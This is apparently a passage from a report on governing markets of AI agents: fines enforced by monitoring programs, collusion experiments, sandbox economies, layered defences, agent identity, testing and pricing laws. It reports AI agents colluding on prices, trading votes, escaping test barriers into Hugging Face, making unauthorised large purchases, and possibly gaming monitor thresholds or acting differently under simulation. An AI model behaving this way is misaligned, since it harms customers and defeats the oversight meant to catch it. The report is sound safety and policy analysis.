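The framework puts its rules in a governance graph, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In a market, the standings might be active, warned, fined and suspended. The graph works as follows:

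1. The market's operator publishes a manifest, a file that lists the standings, the evidence that moves a firm from one to another, and the penalties.
2. After each round, a monitoring program called the Oracle checks public data, such as sales and prices, for signs of collusion.
3. If the signs pass a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, then moves the firm to a worse standing, but only if the manifest allows that move.
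4. The Controller applies the penalty and records it, with the evidence, in a permanent log. Each agent's next prompt includes a notice about its standing.
5. A firm can return to good standing by waiting until a penalty expires or by earning credits for better behaviour.

A simpler graph could have only two standings, active and suspended. It would be easy to understand, but a small pricing anomaly would lead to the same suspension as a cartel.

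The penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding, $p$ is the chance of a penalty and $S$ is what the penalty costs the firm. The agents don't need to share the operator's values.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a companion experiment, also called *Institutional AI*, using a market that Lin and colleagues had studied in 2024. Two firms can each make two products. One firm makes the first product for \$40, compared with \$50 for the other firm, which makes the second product more cheaply. Each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and the price of a product is \$100 minus half its total output. The table shows what Lin and colleagues' numbers imply for each round.

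| What the firms do | Price of each product | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete on both products | \$63.33 | \$1,444 |
| Divide the market, each making only its cheaper product | \$70 | \$1,800 |
| Make 30 units of each product each | \$70 | \$1,500 |

Dividing the market adds \$356 per round to each firm's profit. The experiment's first fine was 35% of a round's profit, or \$630 for a firm earning \$1,800. That fine removes the gain only if the firm expects to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. Repeated violations raised the fine to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. At 100%, an expected fine in about one round out of five is enough to remove the gain.

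### Fines compared with instructions

The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms' agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts included a policy that forbade collusion and market division. The third used the governance graph. In three of the six pairs of agents, both agents ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other three pairs combined two of these models.

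The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4. A higher score means that the firms specialised more, or that one firm dominated a product more, than in a competitive market.

| | No rules | Told not to collude | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written policy lowered the average score of Grok pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph lowered the score for all six pairs.

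Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. In runs with sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round on average. In the example above, a firm that had divided the market from the start would have gained about \$1,400 by then.

The main weakness is that the study measured success by specialisation and dominance, the same two signs the Oracle looked for. Firms can collude without either. In the last row of the first table, both firms hold back output equally. Customers pay as much as in a divided market, and each firm earns more than it would by competing, but the collusion score is zero. The Oracle also looked for firms that changed their output together, so it might have detected such a scheme, but the score would not show whether the Oracle had stopped it. Total profits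 fell by 16% under the graph, which suggests that the firms did not switch to an equally profitable scheme, although the fines explain some of that fall.

The experiment had only two firms, which could not send each other messages. The researchers also warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Still, the result is good evidence that penalties can change what agents do when an instruction doesn't, at least while the monitor can detect the behaviour it is meant to stop.

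Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a governance graph is easier to check than the agents themselves, because a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, while the operator has to check the graph only once. But the operator would have to check it again when more capable agents arrive. The graph works only if penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and a new agent may find a more profitable violation or one that the Oracle can't detect.

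Rules can also give agents something new to trade. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. When the agents had no productive work, they talked but transferred nothing substantial. When work earned rewards but access to tasks was scarce, some agents traded votes for access. Designers who let agents vote on who gets a resource should therefore expect some agents to trade their votes.

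### Separate economies for agents

A governance graph adds penalties to an existing market. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed designing the whole market around agents. In September 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. These economies differ in two ways:

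- **Origin:** Someone may design the economy deliberately, or it may emerge as people start using agents.
- **Permeability:** Events inside the economy may affect the human economy easily, or barriers may keep them apart.

A test market with pretend money is designed on purpose and almost sealed off from the human economy. Shopping agents that use their owners' bank cards in ordinary shops form an economy that nobody designed and that is fully open to the human one. The paper predicts that such undesigned, open economies will become common unless people act to prevent it, and warns that a crash among agents could then spread to everyone else, much as trading programs spread the 2010 flash crash.

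Sealing off an economy of AI agents completely would make it useless, because agents create value by affecting the world outside. One compromise is to give agents their own currency and limit its exchange for ordinary money. If agents used these credits to trade computer time, a collapse in the credits' value would delay some jobs without emptying anyone's bank account. But no single organisation controls how isolated an economy is, since any company can connect its own agents to the outside. Barriers can also fail, as they did when agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face.

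The paper also proposes auctions for sharing scarce resources fairly, based on an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of virtual currency, and AI agents bid on their behalf. The result is fair if it passes the envy test: no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for two holiday flats.

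| | Beach flat is worth | City flat is worth | Buys | Pays | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 90 | 50 | Beach flat | 70 | 30 |
| Second user | 60 | 80 | City flat | 40 | 60 |

The first user ends up with a flat they value at 90, plus 30 credits, for a total of 120. The second user's flat and credits would be worth 110 to the first user. The second user has a total of 140 and would get only 90 by swapping, so neither user envies the other and the auction passes the test.

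If the first user's agent had bid badly and paid 85, that user would have ended up with 105 and preferred the other user's result. Equal budgets therefore don't fully protect people with weaker agents, as the paper acknowledges. Users may not notice the disadvantage, as in Anthropic's trial market. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to take part.

Nobody has yet shown that such an auction would be fair among real users. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a related system that uses auctions and virtual money to coordinate agents. At each stage of a task, agents bid for the chance to contribute, and they earn money if their actions help to complete the task. The agents divided up the work without a central controller. But they were all working on the same task, so this doesn't show that an auction can settle a dispute between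 users.

### Several layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by much of the same team, deals with a larger risk. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another, instead of as a single system. Testing each agent separately could then fail to detect AGI.

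The paper proposes four layers of defence:

1. **Market design** sets the rules, prices and barriers for agents' interactions.
2. **Baseline safety** requires each agent to meet minimum standards before it enters, such as resisting attacks and stopping when an authorised person tells it to.
3. **Monitoring** looks for new dangers, including groups of agents that are becoming much more capable together.
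4. **Regulation** covers legal liability, insurance and international standards.

One proposal in the first layer is to charge agents a fee for harming a shared resource. If an agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for something new. This fee works like the charge in the scheduler example, but setting it requires a good estimate of how useful each entry is, and duplicates are valuable in some databases.

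Under another proposal, an agent would put down a deposit before taking on a risky task and lose it if an independent AI judge found malice or negligence. The judge would then become a target for manipulation and, according to the paper, would need protection of its own.

Several layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If four layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, 1 in 10,000 attacks gets through, but if the same attacks get past all four, 1 in 10 does. Using one language model as the trading agent, the monitor and the judge would make such shared failures more likely.

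The paper also recognises that safety checks can put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive. It suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more, provided customers valued the certificate enough to pay for it. The scheme is a proposal for future networks, and no experiment has tested the four layers together.

### Identifying agents and their permissions

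Penalties and deposits work only if the operator can tell who did what. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. When several agents share a login, nobody can be sure which one acted.

Three kinds of technology each provide part of the answer:

| Technology | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
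|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | Whether the agent is honest or competent |
| Communication protocol | How agents find each other and exchange requests | Whether a message is true, or whether the recipient will act on it |
| Payment mandate | What the user authorised the agent to buy | Whether the purchase is a good one |

The best-known communication protocols are Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools and data. Both give agents from different developers a common format, which reduces one kind of miscoordination. But a common format would not have helped the assistants that placed food orders before reading their messages.

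A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to spend. A limit of \$500 per purchase would have blocked the \$9,000 "membership" that Claude Opus 4.8 bought for its vending-machine business. Stopping twenty frauds of \$450 each would also have required a limit on total spending.

Lasting identities also let agents build reputations. If an agent breaks a promise, others can refuse to deal with it. But an agent that can easily get a new identity can escape a bad reputation, and a developer can change an agent's behaviour by updating its model without changing its identifier. Reputation can also support collusion. If vending-machine agents could look up which rivals had broken price agreements, they could choose more reliable partners for future cartels.

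The standards are still under development. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from February 2026, included basic questions such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to revoke its credentials. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would also look at logs that trace an agent's action back to the person who authorised it.

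The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that nobody had ratified a standard for agent identity by the middle of the year. In late October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

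### Testing agents in groups

A certificate of safety is only as good as the tests behind it. A 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* cites, recommends staged testing that combines simulation, benchmarks, observation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. A company with a new purchasing agent might apply this as follows:

1. Let the agent trade with suppliers' agents from several developers in a simulated market.
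2. Run it through a fixed set of scenarios, so that the company can compare it with earlier versions.
3. Have testers send it agents that lie, impersonate its owner or flood it with requests.
4. Let it deal with a few real suppliers under a low spending limit, and record what both sides' agents do.

Each stage makes up for a weakness in another. An agent may behave differently in a simulation because it recognises that it is being simulated, while a short trial with real suppliers may be too small to reveal a rare failure. If all four stages give similar results, the company has much better evidence than any single stage could provide.

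The number of possible groups makes thorough testing difficult. Ten models can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four, if the same model can appear more than once. Lee's pricing experiment suggests that results for one group may not predict those for another, so testers would have to concentrate on the combinations that people are most likely to use.

Anderson found that developers publish little testing of this kind. Developers' system cards, the safety reports released with new models, mostly cover single agents, and even Vending-Bench Arena uses only a handful of agents.

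### Trading halts

Financial markets already have automatic rules for stopping harmful feedback between programs. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges adopted or tightened two kinds of halt:

- **Market-wide halts:** If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon.
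- **Limits on single shares:** A share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The first rule gives people time to find out whether bad news or a runaway program caused a fall. Even the five-second halt during the 2010 crash seems to have helped prices recover. The second rule would have prevented the trades at a penny in that crash.

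*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes similar circuit breakers for AI agents. These could trip when transactions between agents suddenly rise or when one group seizes most of a resource, and the response could range from slowing down a few agents to pausing the whole market. An alarm based on message volume might have alerted OpenAI's staff early to their agents' message board.

Halts work only if an operator can stop everyone and the danger develops quickly. A rule triggered by a 7% fall in a day would not detect petrol stations whose margins rise over a year. Agents might also rush to sell if they expect a halt, which would make the fall worse.

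### Laws on pricing algorithms

Competition law deals with slower harm. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "common" pricing algorithms. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is common if two or more users have it and it uses competitors' data to set prices or other terms. The law forbids two things:

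- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade;
- coercing someone into adopting the prices it recommends.

The law also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint must describe facts that make an illegal agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. This matters for algorithms because matching prices alone can't show whether firms agreed on them. Whether federal courts will apply the easier standard is an open question, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). A companion law, SB 763, introduced civil penalties and raised the maximum criminal penalties, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains.

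California's law covers every industry, while New York's covers only residential rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith point out in *AB 325 and SB 763*. But lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, think California's law may change little in practice, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

The law fits the allegations against RealPage much better than it fits independent agents. Two petrol stations that each write their own pricing program don't share a common algorithm, even if the programs learn to match each other's prices. The case is less clear when two shops use agents that run on the same language model and read each other's public prices. This arrangement might meet the definition of a common algorithm, but a prosecutor would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

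European Union law leaves a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, this rule also covers algorithms, and firms can't escape liability by blaming their software. But a firm may adapt independently to its competitors' visible prices, so tacit collusion can remain legal.

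The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reported in October that Maryland had a ban in force and that 24 US states were considering more. Some recent measures instead target the use of personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council approved one in November. Such a ban protects customers from price discrimination but doesn't stop two sellers from charging everyone the same high price.

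Critics think lawmakers are moving too fast. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026), published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that vague laws that differ from place to place leave companies unsure what they may do. This objection is reasonable against a broad ban, because coordinating algorithms don't always raise prices, but it is weaker against a narrow rule, such as the limit in RealPage's settlement on sharing competitors' confidential data.

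### Central rules, variety or better training

Most of these remedies rely on a central authority, such as a market operator or a government. Supporters can point out that the dinner assistants had a reason to wait only after someone changed the payoffs, and that fines reduced collusion when instructions didn't. But an authority can make mistakes or serve its own interests, and a flaw in its rules affects every agent. In open environments, there may be no authority to set rules.

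Hector Zenil and colleagues at King's College London favour variety instead. Their argument, which *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) summarises, has two steps:

1. Any AI system powerful enough to be generally intelligent will sometimes behave in ways that nobody predicted, so perfect alignment is mathematically impossible.
2. People should therefore maintain many AI systems with different goals and values, so that when one behaves harmfully, others can counteract it.

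In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they had gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

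The second step doesn't follow from the first. Even if no system is perfectly safe, a varied group could do more harm than a uniform one. For variety to prevent harm, the group's members would have to notice when one of them was behaving badly, want to stop it and be able to. The test measured the opinions models expressed, not whether they could stop each other from acting. Being easy to influence is also a risk, as Hussain and Nielbo's conformity tests showed.

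Other experiments give mixed support for the idea that variety reduces correlated failures. The highest collusion score without rules in the *Institutional AI* experiment, 3.60, came from a mixed pair. Kohli's simulated advisers caused smaller crashes when they used different selling rules, but not when they used models from different providers. Variety seems to help when it changes the behaviour that causes the harm.

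The third option is to train each agent better. Newer Claude models, for example, reached truces more often and were better at detecting a lying scout. Training also works wherever an agent operates, even where no authority can fine it. The market experiment compared fines with an added instruction, not with training that made the agents unwilling to collude, so it is limited evidence against this option.

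However, training an agent to serve its own user better can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. The agent would also have to give weight to the interests of other agents' users, and a developer whose agents conceded too readily might lose customers to competitors. Pierucci and colleagues suggest combining training with institutions by running agents under well-designed rules, collecting examples of how they behave when following the rules benefits them, and training new models on those examples. Nobody has shown yet that the resulting models would keep behaving well once the penalties for breaking the rules were removed.

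### How the remedies fit the four scenarios

A dash means that the remedy does little for that scenario.

| Remedy | Shared resources | Influence on behaviour | Communication | Adversarial interaction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance graph | Could fine agents that take too much | Makes collusion less profitable | Tells agents their standing | Could penalise visible sabotage | One experiment on two-firm markets |
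| Sandbox economy with equal-budget auctions | Divides scarce goods by bidding | Limits the spread of a crash | – | Equalises budgets but not skill | Proposal |
| Four layers of defence | Charges for harm to shared goods | Pauses runaway activity | Filters malicious content | Makes agents risk a deposit | Proposal |
| Identifiers, protocols and mandates | Show who used what | Make reputations possible | Establish the sender and a common format | Help to trace attackers and cap losses | Standards under development |
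| Staged group testing | Finds hoarding and flooding | Finds copying and collusion | Finds ignored or false messages | Finds weaknesses before attackers do | Methods in use, but rare in system cards |
| Trading halts | – | Interrupt feedback between programs | – | Limit the damage from some attacks | Long use in financial markets, none shown for language-model agents |
| Pricing laws | – | Cover agreements and coercion, not independent price-matching | Restrict some sharing of competitors' data | – | In force, with little evidence yet of their effect |
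| Varied ecosystem | May prevent identical choices | May reduce correlated failures | Adds different views | Agents may check one another | Small role-playing test and mixed results elsewhere |
| Better training of each agent | Can teach restraint | Can reduce copying of bad behaviour | Can improve the use of information | Can make truces more likely | Several experiments, mostly on copies of one model |
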